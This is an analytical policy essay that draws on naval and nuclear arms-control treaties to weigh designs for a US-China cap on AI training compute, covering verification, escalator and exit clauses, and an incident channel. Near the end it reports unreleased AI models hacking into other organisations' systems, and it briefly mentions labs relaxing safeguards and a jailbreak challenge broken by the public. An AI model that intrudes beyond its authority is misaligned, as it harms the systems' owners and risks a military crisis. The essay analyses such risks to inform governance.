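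They did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea, since knowing what a rival is doing does not by itself deter it. The information can also stop when it is most needed. Wolfsthal wrote in 2020 that New START gave the United States irreplaceable information about Russian nuclear activities. Russia stopped the inspections in 2022, the year it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The sceptics' paradox

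Sceptics doubt that agreements achieve much of this. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) summarises their argument, which the strategist Colin Gray popularised. Rivals will not agree to limit their weapons if the rivalry is dangerous, and limits are irrelevant if it is not. On this view, treaties mostly record what states would have done anyway. Marc Trachtenberg has also doubted how much weapons treaties achieve by themselves. His history of the test ban supports this doubt, since the bargain over Germany mattered more than the ban on tests.

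Several other treaties fit the sceptics' view. The United States stayed below its naval limits in the 1920s, stopped adding land-based missiles before SALT I froze their number, and gave up biological weapons before it signed the convention against them.

The ABM Treaty fits less well with the view that states sign only what they would do anyway. Nixon had planned twelve missile-defence sites, although Congress might not have paid for them all. The Soviet Union later broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. If the treaty had required only what the Soviet Union would have done anyway, the Soviets would have had no reason to break it, or to dismantle an expensive radar to comply with it.

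*To Arms Control or Not* examines why some rivals negotiate and others don't. It compares the superpowers with Britain and France, which competed at sea for much of the nineteenth century without any arms diplomacy. Only one of the three explanations it tests accounts for much of the difference: the superpowers treated their arms competition as part of their whole relationship, while the British and French naval race had little connection with the rest of their diplomacy. Britain and France never went to war with each other during that race, so having no agreement does not always lead to disaster.

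If the sceptics are right, partial agreements also do little harm. A treaty that only records existing plans does not freeze the balance of power or push money into more dangerous weapons. Critics therefore cannot easily argue both that treaties change nothing and that they leave a country weak. They could argue, though, that treaties restrain only one side. A democracy might hold back because its voters and legislators take the treaty seriously, while its rival signs only what suits it and cheats on the rest. The treaty on biological weapons did not restrain the United States in this way, because the country had already given them up.

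### Do arms races lead to war?

If arms races make war more likely, an agreement that stops one should make war less likely. Political scientists have tested whether arms races have this effect by studying militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. They compare how often these disputes become wars with and without an arms race beforehand. Michael Wallace published an early comparison in 1979, Paul Diehl challenged it in 1983, and Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in 1997.

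| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Share that became wars | Other disputes | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 82% | 71 | 4% |
| Diehl | 13 | 23% | 73 | 12% |
| Sample | 53 | 26% | 204 | 8% |

Wallace's result depended heavily on the world wars, which he split into many pairs of countries. His method could also count a build-up by only one side as a race. Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure and, with a different one, found a gap small enough to be due to chance. Sample applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes between major states. If arms races and war had no connection, a gap as large as Sample's would appear only about three times in 10,000. Sample also found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years.

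All three counts begin with a dispute, so they leave out any arms race that deterred one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and saw no sign that the races deterred either.

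Hostility could still cause both the arming and the war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and his co-authors tried to allow for hostility by modelling the start of disputes separately from their escalation to war, and still found the link. But hostility is hard to measure, so their model may not remove all its influence. Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a build-up may be a state's best response to a dangerous situation. Stopping it would then leave the state weaker without making its rival less threatening.

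In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) found some evidence that arming prevents conflict, using data on 161 countries over 75 years. A 12 per cent rise in a country's military spending had no clear effect on its risk of conflict in the next few years, but lowered the risk ten years later by 2 per cent. This is a drop of about half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years studied. The drop came from civil wars, not wars between states.

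They also looked at pairs of countries and found that higher joint spending had no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. It reduced conflict only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as helping the other country's enemies. On that broader count, an 11 per cent rise in joint spending lowered the risk of conflict ten years later by 5.3 per cent, but this estimate is based on only 61 conflicts.

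These studies measure arms races and budgets, not treaties, so they are only indirect evidence of how much an agreement might help. In Sample's data, 26 per cent of disputes after an arms race became wars, compared with 8 per cent of other disputes. If arms races caused a third of that gap and hostility caused the rest, an agreement that ended a race would lower the risk of a dispute becoming a war from 26 to 20 per cent. That would be a large benefit, but an agreement that only moved the race to other weapons might bring none of it.

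### Who signs agreements

Selection bias is a problem for the seemingly more direct test of comparing rivals that signed agreements with rivals that did not. The two groups may have faced different risks from the start, so a difference in how often they fought might have nothing to do with the agreements.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals. Half have calm relations and a 5 per cent risk of war, and half have tense relations and a 25 per cent risk. Fifty pairs sign agreements that have no effect.

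| Who signs | Risk of war among signers | Risk among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 40 calm pairs and 10 tense pairs | 9% | 21% |
| 10 calm pairs and 40 tense pairs | 21% | 9% |

Agreements that have no effect on the risk of war seem to cut it by more than half if mostly calm pairs of states sign them, and to more than double it if mostly tense pairs do.

Rivals have reached agreements both when relations were improving and when they were tense. Egel and Vaynman point out that the superpowers signed SALT I during a thaw but negotiated their 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles amid high tension. In *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, Bonin (2016) compares nuclear rivals since 1949 and argues that whether they accept limits depends on a combination of their military balance, how hostile they are and how similarly they think about nuclear weapons. Because all three could also affect the risk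 of war, a researcher would have to account for each before crediting or blaming a treaty.

Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing states that were about equally likely to sign. In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu did this for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, using each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is evidence that a treaty can change what states do, though not that it prevents wars.

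### Uncertainty or haste in the AI race

Whether a limit on AI would be better than none depends on how dangerous competition would be without it. Two chapters of the Perry World House collection, which the research organisation RAND published in September 2025, differ on how great that danger is. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

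Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI arrives. States that cannot tell what their rivals can do, or whether a new capability is meant for defence, tend to assume the worst. They may arm faster, or decide that striking soon is safer than falling behind. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through repeated crises. AI could be worse, because much of its progress is in code and data that outsiders can't see. Slowing development could therefore prolong this dangerous period.

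Kreps also expects AGI to make crises safer once it exists. It could simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade, for example, or warn leaders of consequences they had missed. If governments tested their plans on systems with shared formats and assumptions, their expectations might become more alike.

Miles Brundage thinks the haste itself is the danger, because developers gain by being first and so cut corners on safety and security. He notes that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. As armed forces adopt AI, Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. He also fears that a state might attack because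 it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

Their disagreement comes down to a few assumptions.

| | Kreps | Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI will arrive | In 15 to 30 years | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer |
| The main danger before then | Not knowing what rivals can do | Cutting corners to stay ahead |
| Whether rivals can follow each other's progress | Well enough, from published tests and signs of computing power | Roughly, but checking how chips are used needs new methods |
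| What AGI would do in a crisis | Help leaders foresee consequences | Add new dangers, including loss of control |

AI progress has since followed Brundage's timetable much more closely than Kreps's, although Brundage's deadline is still a year away. If AGI is close, a cap lasting a few years would make the wait that worries Kreps proportionally much longer. But without the cap, developers would have little time to make AGI safe, which strengthens Brundage's case for slowing down.

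Kreps's argument depends on openness. A fast, secret race would combine the haste that Brundage fears with the ignorance that Kreps fears, and Kreps accepts that a state hoping for a lead might prefer secrecy. The arrival of AGI might not end the uncertainty, since rivals would then wonder what the next system could do. Fearon gives another reason for doubt in his chapter of the same collection, where he argues that even AGI could not predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because too much depends on details that nobody can observe. AGI might still help leaders think through a crisis, but they would have little reason to trust a precise forecast from it.

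Brundage's evidence has a weakness too, because it comes mostly from competition between companies, many of them American. An agreement with China would not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from rushing to release products before each other. A cap on training would limit what they could race to build, but they might not test for any longer unless the agreement also set testing standards.

A hypothetical example shows what each side would need to be right about. Suppose AGI is five years away, each year of waiting carries a 1 per cent risk of war, and the arrival of AGI carries a further 10 per cent risk. Suppose also that a cap delays AGI by three years.

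| Case | Years of waiting | Yearly risk | Risk at arrival | Total risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5 | 1% | 10% | 14.4% |
| Cap makes arrival much safer | 8 | 1% | 5% | 12.3% |
| Cap makes arrival slightly safer | 8 | 1% | 8% | 15.1% |
| Cap with inspections, arrival no safer | 8 | 0.5% | 10% | 13.5% |

With these numbers, a cap that does not reduce uncertainty helps only if it lowers the risk when AGI arrives to below about 7 per cent. If inspections halve the yearly risk, the cap helps even when AGI is just as dangerous on arrival. Kreps's argument therefore counts mainly against a cap that slows development without letting either side see what the other is doing.

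Governments could also learn about each other's AI progress without agreeing to a cap. Kreps wants them to be able to track it through signs such as energy use and computing power. Brundage suggests giving notice of major new models and arranging visits to research facilities. These steps would reduce uncertainty without slowing anyone down, so governments could take them before they know whether Kreps or Brundage is right about speed.

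The collection's editors think the outcome of the dispute will probably depend on whether competition has the effects Brundage describes, and whether it makes openness less likely even after AGI arrives. Researchers could study the first question by comparing how long laboratories test models when a competitor is about to release one with how long they test them at other times. For the second, they could track whether laboratories publish less about their models as the race gets closer.

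Kreps's claims can be tested too. Before each major release, American and Chinese analysts could record what they expect the other country's model to do, then compare their estimates with the results. If their errors grew over the years, a long wait would look more dangerous. Researchers could also give American and Chinese models the same imaginary crisis and compare their forecasts with what experienced officials from both countries do in an exercise. If the models' forecasts differed, or matched each other but not what the officials did, AGI would be less likely to calm a real crisis in the way Kreps hopes.

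## Design features that reduced the risks in past treaties

A cap on AI does more good if each side can see that the other is keeping to it, whether the greater danger is haste or uncertainty. The negotiators of the naval and nuclear treaties knew that their limits were partial and that rivals might cheat, so they added clauses to keep the limits from doing harm. Some of these clauses worked well, others were hardly tested, and a few reduced one risk by increasing another.

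### Checking and counting

SALT I relied on satellites instead of inspectors. In both 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide their forces from them. Without those promises, either side could have blinded a satellite or put roofs over its silos. Egel and Vaynman note that satellites made inspections unnecessary for some agreements, at a time when Soviet leaders worried about what foreign visitors might learn.

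Satellite photographs can be ambiguous, so the two countries also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise suspicions in private. Two disputes raised there could otherwise have turned into public accusations of cheating. In 1973 the Americans asked about new holes that looked like extra silos at Soviet missile bases. Soviet officials explained that they were underground control posts, and later evidence supported this. The Soviet side complained about large shelters that crews had put over American silos during construction, and in 1977 the United States cut the shelters to about half their size.

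The commission was less useful against a real violation. American satellites spotted the radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet Union took six years to admit that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. Egel and Vaynman point out that the treaty survived anyway, and that the two countries agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles while the dispute was unresolved.

START, signed in 1991, added inspectors and a better way of counting warheads. Each type of missile counted as a fixed number of warheads, whatever an individual missile carried: ten for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, and three for the American Minuteman III. Each side could have 4,900 warheads on its ballistic missiles, so one SS-18 used up as much of the allowance as ten single-warhead missiles. SALT I had frozen the number of launchers without limiting warheads, which let both sides keep competing by putting more warheads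 on each missile. START discouraged this displacement and also made the Soviet Union halve its force of SS-18s.

Counting rules can also create loopholes. New START counted each bomber as one warhead towards its limit of 1,550, so a fleet of 50 bombers with 16 weapons each would count as 50 warheads instead of 800. In *Arms Control* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CSBA, former Pentagon official Eric Edelman writes that this rule let both sides have more warheads than the limit suggested, and that Russia eventually did.

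Verification still has the best record of any feature discussed here. Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. But verification works only while both governments allow it, and Russia stopped the inspections in 2022.

In an AI agreement, each side could promise not to hide its data centres or tamper with monitoring equipment. A standing commission could deal with ambiguous signs, such as a sudden rise in a site's power use. A START-style counting rule would treat each data centre as carrying out the largest training run its chips allowed, unless the owner could show otherwise. The 100,000-chip centre in the earlier examples would count as 3.5 × 10^26 operations every 100 days, even if it only answered customers' questions. Under a compute cap, this rule would discourage companies from stockpiling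 chips, and it would constrain the United States more because of its lead in chips.

### Links to other limits, and a duty to keep negotiating

Negotiators can reduce displacement by limiting several things at once or by tying one limit to another. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union tied the limits on missile defences in the ABM Treaty to limits on offensive missiles by signing both agreements on the same day. The American delegation also warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if a fuller agreement on offensive weapons did not follow within five years.

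The five years passed without a fuller agreement, and the United States stayed in the treaty. It had little to gain from carrying out its threat to leave, since the Soviet Union could then have built more defences while still adding missiles.

A later link between two treaties did more harm. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Russian parliament approved it in 2000 on the condition that the ABM Treaty remained in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II. The ban on the missiles that created the strongest incentive to strike first never took effect. Linking treaties may discourage a state from leaving one of them, but if it leaves anyway, both treaties can end.

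Treaties can also require the parties to negotiate later over what they left out, though this does not guarantee agreement. The Washington naval treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, required a conference eight years after it took effect to consider changes that new technology might make necessary. The powers met earlier, in London in 1930, and closed much of the loophole for cruisers. The 1930 treaty required another conference, but Japan walked out of that one. SALT I and the 1963 test ban also committed their parties to seek fuller treaties, but neither SALT II nor the full test ban has entered into force.

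Eight years would be far too long to wait in AI. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the same amount of compute could do about 6,600 times as much after eight years. An AI agreement would need a review at least every year, and probably a standing group of engineers who could propose changes between reviews. Negotiators could also link a cap on training to a limit on chips, so that neither side built up a large reserve of chips to use when the cap ended.

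### The escalator clause of 1930

A fixed limit can become dangerous when a country outside the agreement starts to arm. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, dealt with this through its "escalator clause". If new warships built by an outside power threatened the security of the United States, Britain or Japan, the threatened country could exceed its limits. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportional increases in the same categories of ship.

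Britain used the clause on 15 July 1936, six months before the treaty expired, announcing that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported that the United States decided "very reluctantly" to do the same, and noted that the treaty allowed both decisions.

Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so a proportionate increase would have been about 28,000 tons. *Old Naval Vessels*, on Papers Past, reported that Japan instead proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. The treaty's adjustment clause did not allow a country to move its share into another category. The Americans objected and suggested that Japan invoke the clause separately for submarines, which it did as the treaty expired. An adjustment clause can therefore give a country a way to shift its buildup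 from one type of weapon to another.

Britain also stretched the clause. In December 1936 the minister responsible for the navy, Sir Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that the government was considering using it to keep five old cruisers. He argued that the international situation had got worse (Hansard, 1936), although the clause required a threat from new ships. The United States had no objection, so this caused no quarrel. All these uses came in the treaty's last six months, so they show that the procedure could work but not that it could have kept a treaty in force for years.

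A similar clause in the next naval treaty showed how much adjustment depends on information. The United States, Britain and France agreed in 1936 to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, but Japan did not join and refused to disclose what it was building. In a 1938 telegram published by the U.S. State Department, American officials admitted that they had no completely convincing evidence that Japan was building an oversized ship, but they wanted to raise the limit because they considered Japan's secrecy itself a threat. That June the parties settled on 45,000 tons, more than Britain had wanted, according to Hansard (1938). Japan was already building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

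The 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles shows the risk of having no escalator clause. The ban bound only the United States and Russia, while China, Pakistan and others built missiles of the banned ranges. Edelman recounts that Russia's defence minister raised the problem with the Americans in 2005 and 2007, and that the United States refused to help Russia end the treaty. The two countries then asked other states to join the ban, without success. Edelman believes Russia decided around 2008 to develop banned missiles. An escalator clause might have given Russia a legal alternative by letting both sides deploy a limited number openly, though Russia might still have cheated.

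A compute cap would face the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that about 18 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone outside the United States and China. An escalator clause could let both countries raise their caps in proportion if a third country trained a larger model. The cap would also need to fall as algorithms became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, negotiators would have to cut a cap of 10^26 operations to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. They would first need to agree on how to measure the efficiency gain.

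The escalator clause did not help a party that outgrew its own share, which was Japan's complaint. Under the 1922 treaty, such a country could ask for a conference, but any other party could refuse to change the terms. An AI agreement could set dates for adjusting the limits by a formula. China might accept a low share more easily if it knew how the share could grow, though the United States would have to accept in advance that its own might shrink.

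### The 1963 test ban and its four safeguards

After the Soviet Union's sudden return to testing in 1961, American officers did not want to be caught unprepared again. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests free. Before supporting it, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for four safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests
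- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or American security required it
- better ways to detect violations and to follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

The first two safeguards protected against complacency, the third against the other side suddenly breaking out of the treaty, and the fourth against it continuing the arms race in secret. Kennedy accepted all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

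The United States and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. For years the United States kept a base at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific ready for such tests, but it let much of this capacity decline in the 1970s, and the treaty still held. Both countries could develop nearly all the weapons they wanted by testing underground, so neither had much reason to resume atmospheric tests. The safeguards probably did more to win over the Joint Chiefs and the Senate than to deter Moscow, although the two effects are hard to separate.

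Readiness could matter more under a compute cap. In the earlier example of a hidden cluster, the rival could respond at once, so the cheating state had to stay hidden for 18 months to finish first, and had about a 35 per cent chance of doing so. If the rival's engineers were out of practice and needed six months to prepare, the cheating state would have to stay hidden for only 12 months, and its chance would rise to 50 per cent.

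A government could stay ready by keeping an experienced team together, testing large clusters with permitted work and planning how to take chips from other uses in an emergency. But from outside, these preparations would look much like preparations to break the agreement. A country with a complete plan for a forbidden run, and the data and chips already in place, could say it was only guarding against its rival. The Soviet Union spent months preparing its test sites before it had decided to resume testing.

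Both sides could reduce this suspicion by keeping declared reserves that take time to use. Each government could, for example, disconnect the cables that join its largest clusters and let inspectors confirm that they stay disconnected. If reconnecting them took a month of visible work, each side could still respond to a breach, but neither could abandon the agreement overnight. The month would also delay an honest state's response, so the reserve would have to be large enough to compensate.

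### The political treaties of 1921 and 1922

The Washington naval treaty was one of three agreements that together aimed to reduce tension in Asia and the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The other two dealt with disputes that the navies might have fought over. In the Four-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect each other's Pacific islands and to consult if another country threatened them. The treaty also ended the alliance between Britain and Japan, which American officials had feared might draw Britain into a war on Japan's side. In the Nine-Power Treaty, the states with interests in China promised to respect its independence and territory.

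A political settlement reduces the motive for war, so it can help even if the limits on weapons later fail. Edelman considers this the most important lesson of the naval treaties. He thinks arms limits will fail without a matching improvement in political relations. In his view, the negotiators of 1922 at least tried to address the causes of rivalry, while Cold War negotiators concentrated on weapons.

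The settlement over China lasted less than ten years. Neither treaty obliged anyone to fight for its terms, and when Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the other signatories protested but did not force it to leave. The unwritten bargain over Germany in 1963 lasted much longer, perhaps because a large American army in West Germany backed it. Edelman's rule also has exceptions, such as the ABM Treaty, which survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostile years that followed. Political settlement seems to help arms limits last, but it is not always necessary, and it is weak if no one will enforce it.

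For AI, the closest equivalent would be an understanding about Taiwan, since either country would be most tempted to use an advantage in AI during a crisis there. A full settlement seems far off, but a smaller step, modelled on the Four-Power Treaty, would be a duty to consult before either side uses a new AI capability in a military crisis.

### How long treaties last and how states leave them

An end date or a right to withdraw keeps a state from being bound indefinitely to a balance that no longer suits it. A notice period before withdrawal gives the other parties time to respond.

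| Agreement | Planned length | Notice required to leave | Must the state give a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party ends it | 2 years | No |
| Test ban, 1963 | Unlimited | 3 months | No |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes |
| SALT I freeze, 1972 | 5 years | 6 months | Yes |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Yes |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Yes |

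In 1922 the naval powers agreed to limits on their fleets that bound them for nearly fifteen years, though a country at war could suspend its obligations. After Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, the limits held for two more years, and the treaty required the parties to meet within a year. When the limits expired, navy minister Nagano Osami welcomed Japan's release from what he considered an unjust restriction, as Papers Past's *Naval Freedom* reported, and less than five years later he argued for war before the Emperor.

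The nuclear treaties let a party leave more quickly, but only if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had endangered its "supreme interests". All of those in the table except the test ban also required the party to tell the other side what the events were. Arms control agreements are unusual in requiring states to explain their withdrawal, but they generally let the departing state judge whether its reason is good enough (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). The requirement may embarrass a government with a weak case, but it doesn't prevent withdrawal.

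North Korea showed how a state can abuse a notice period. In 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day to go. In January 2003, a few weeks after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it would leave the next day, saying that only one day of the notice remained. Finke notes that many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal.

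### Leaving the ABM Treaty and losing New START

The exit clause in the 1972 ABM Treaty allowed the United States to respond legally to a threat that the negotiators had not foreseen. North Korea tested a long-range missile in 1998, and the Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty to allow a small missile defence, but the negotiations failed. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty, arguing that it prevented the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or hostile smaller states. The United States left six months later.

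The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty caused no immediate crisis. President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake, but in May 2002 Russia still signed a treaty that would cut each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. The longer-term effects look worse. Besides ending START II, the withdrawal gave Russia a reason to develop weapons that could get around missile defences. Putin presented several of them in 2018, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and described them as a response to the withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway. By then the two countries were on bad terms for many other reasons, including the war in Ukraine.

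New START expired because it allowed only one extension, of five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Edelman writes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, to press Russia into talks about its short-range nuclear weapons and new types of missile, which the treaty did not cover. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the main limits.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump rejected an extension and called for a new, modernised treaty. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Neither country needs new missiles to exceed the old limits, because both have spare warheads in storage and missiles with room for them. These reserves would allow a faster build-up once the limits ended, as chips would after a compute cap ended.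 The inspections that might have revealed a build-up had already stopped when the treaty expired. Ten months is too short to judge whether the expiry has made war more likely.

### What most treaties say about leaving

Koremenos and Nau studied a random sample of 142 treaties on many subjects in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Sixty per cent had an exit clause, as Helfer reports, but more than half of the security treaties did not. Where treaties require notice, the period is usually twelve or six months. Using Koremenos and Nau's data on 86 agreements, Finke finds that a four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

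The three months' notice in the test ban and New START is therefore short by general standards, although warning is especially important with nuclear weapons. Governments seem to want to be able to leave a treaty quickly when their survival may be at stake. They may also have relied on the time it takes to build weapons for further warning.

Leaving a treaty can harm a state's interests even when it is legal. The political scientist Averell Schmidt found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the remaining members ratify fewer agreements with it. That may discourage a state from leaving over a minor grievance, though probably not when it thinks its safety is at risk.

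### Finke's exit plan for AI

Finke considers how an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap training compute should end. None of the eight treaties or groups of treaties he examined specified the conditions under which its limits would no longer be needed. They mostly set a duration or rules for withdrawal.

He proposes a five-year term, during which the parties would set up an organisation to define the conditions for safely raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

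Setting the conditions is the hardest part. One possible condition is a powerful model that gives no harmful answers when well-paid testers spend a fixed time trying to make it misbehave. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding one method that worked on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A condition that seems strict could therefore let an unsafe model pass.

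A state could also leave early with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke chose four months by imagining a country outside the agreement that had enough chips for a training run at the cap and was starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre was 12 months, but builders had completed one frontier facility in about four. With four months' notice, the signatories could be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready to train, whereas a 12-month notice period might bind them for another eight months.

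This reasoning depends on how fast outsiders can build and how early the signatories find out. Finke accepts that construction may become faster and that better monitoring of chips could warn the signatories earlier. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington naval treaty did fairly well and withdrawals from later treaties were controversial. But he warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that restricts its freedom too much, and this risk exists even without outsiders.

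The five-year term has a larger weakness. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be almost 100 times as large after five years, and developers who expected the agreement to lapse would prepare for its end. Finke recognises that developers would do this and prefers to raise the cap in steps. But since the parties must agree on the conditions for raising it, a country that expects to win an open race could refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. It would be safer for the old cap to stay in place during a dispute and rise slowly on a schedule set in advance.

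### Where the features conflict

Easy exit makes an agreement more attractive to join, but also makes breakout easier. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), an article on nuclear agreements, describes the same conflict, between negotiators' wish for lasting results and the need for enough flexibility to satisfy politicians at home. Rivals may also want different terms. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger loses more by agreeing to terms that make leaving difficult. If the United States expected its lead in chips to grow, it would have reason to ask for a short notice period, and China would have reason to refuse.

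A notice period of the same length gives much less protection in AI than it did with ships or missile defences.

| Case | Notice | Time from the end of the limit to the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese battleships | 2 years | About 5 years, when the *Yamato* entered service |
| American missile defences | 6 months | About 2 years, when the first new interceptor was in place |
| AI training run above the cap, in the earlier example | 4 months, as Finke proposes | About 1 month |

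In the first two cases, most of the warning came from the time needed to build the weapons. Under an AI agreement, most of it would have to come from the notice period, and a state could cheat during that period. The 100,000-chip data centre could carry out about 4 × 10^26 operations in four months, four times the cap of 10^26. Inspectors would therefore have to stay until the last day of the notice period. If a state expelled them early, as North Korea did, the others should be free to respond at once.

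Inspections deter cheating but can expose secrets, so New START's negotiators limited what inspectors could see. Crews could cover the warheads, which let inspectors count them without seeing their design. The treaty also limited inspections of the warheads on missiles to ten a year.

Ten random inspections a year can be enough to catch large-scale cheating. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors check ten missiles a year at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, in the first year and about 88 per cent over two years. If the country cheats on only 20 missiles, the first-year chance falls to about 40 per cent, but cheating on that scale also matters less.

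Inspectors of AI could similarly check a random sample of work from declared data centres, without seeing most of a company's work. Sampling would work less well for AI than for missiles, because one hidden training run could matter more than 20 extra warheads, and sampling declared sites would not find a secret site. Egel and Vaynman suggest that an outside body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency in the nuclear field, can sometimes do the checking instead of a rival. Both sides would then have to trust that body to catch violations and keep their secrets.

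The table below compares the features by how well the historical record supports them.

| Feature | Risk it reduces | Strength of the evidence | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected satellites and a consultative commission | Hidden racing | Fairly strong for ambiguous cases, weaker for deliberate cheating | No hiding of data centres, and a standing technical commission |
| Counting rules and inspections | Displacement and hidden racing | Strong while both sides cooperate | Count each data centre by its largest possible run, and sample its work |
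| Linked limits | Displacement | Mixed, since the end of one treaty helped to end another | Limit chips as well as training runs |
| Duty to negotiate | Displacement and frozen balance | Weak, with one clear success in 1930 | Reviews at least once a year |
| Escalator clause | Frozen balance, when outsiders arm | Weak, because states used it only briefly | Caps that rise if outsiders exceed them and fall as algorithms improve |
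| Readiness | Breakout and lulling | Moderate for winning support, weak for deterring breakout | Declared reserves that take visible work to use |
| Political settlement | The motive for war | Mixed, and better where troops backed it | Consultation before using new AI capabilities in a crisis |
| Fixed term and notice | Frozen balance and breakout | Mixed, and dependent on how fast a state can build | Stepwise increases, and inspectors who stay through the notice period |

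## Which AI agreements run which risks

Counting rules, notice periods and declared reserves are useful only when an agreement limits something a rival could build up. Little of what the United States and China have agreed or discussed on AI sets such a limit. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods leave both countries free to build what they like, and a rule on human involvement restricts only how they use what they build. Of these measures, a state could gain most by evading a compute cap, because a cap would restrict what it can build.

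### A channel for AI incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their unreleased models had hacked into other organisations' systems (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). If such a model had got into a Chinese military network, Beijing could have mistaken the accident for an American attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns of this confusion, and adds in *Beyond the AI Race* that AI systems act so fast that governments would have little time to work out what had happened. An unofficial group of American and Chinese experts thinks leaders might have only minutes (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

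A channel would let one government explain its actions to the other, which is safer than leaving the other to interpret them. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

The other side still has to believe the explanation. Suppose one in ten serious intrusions is an accident, the rest are deliberate, and governments always report accidents truthfully. If one attacker in three falsely claims an accident, only 25 per cent of accident claims are true, but if one in thirty does, 77 per cent are true. A government that calls to explain an intrusion could support its claim by sending records of what the model did, though these might also reveal how the model got in.

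Each side can make regular test calls to check that someone answers. It cannot check that the other side reports every incident, but it may discover those that affect its own networks. An attacker could use a false report to gain time, but without the channel it could make the same claim through an embassy. Failure would usually be visible, because a call would go unanswered or the victim would discover an unreported incident.

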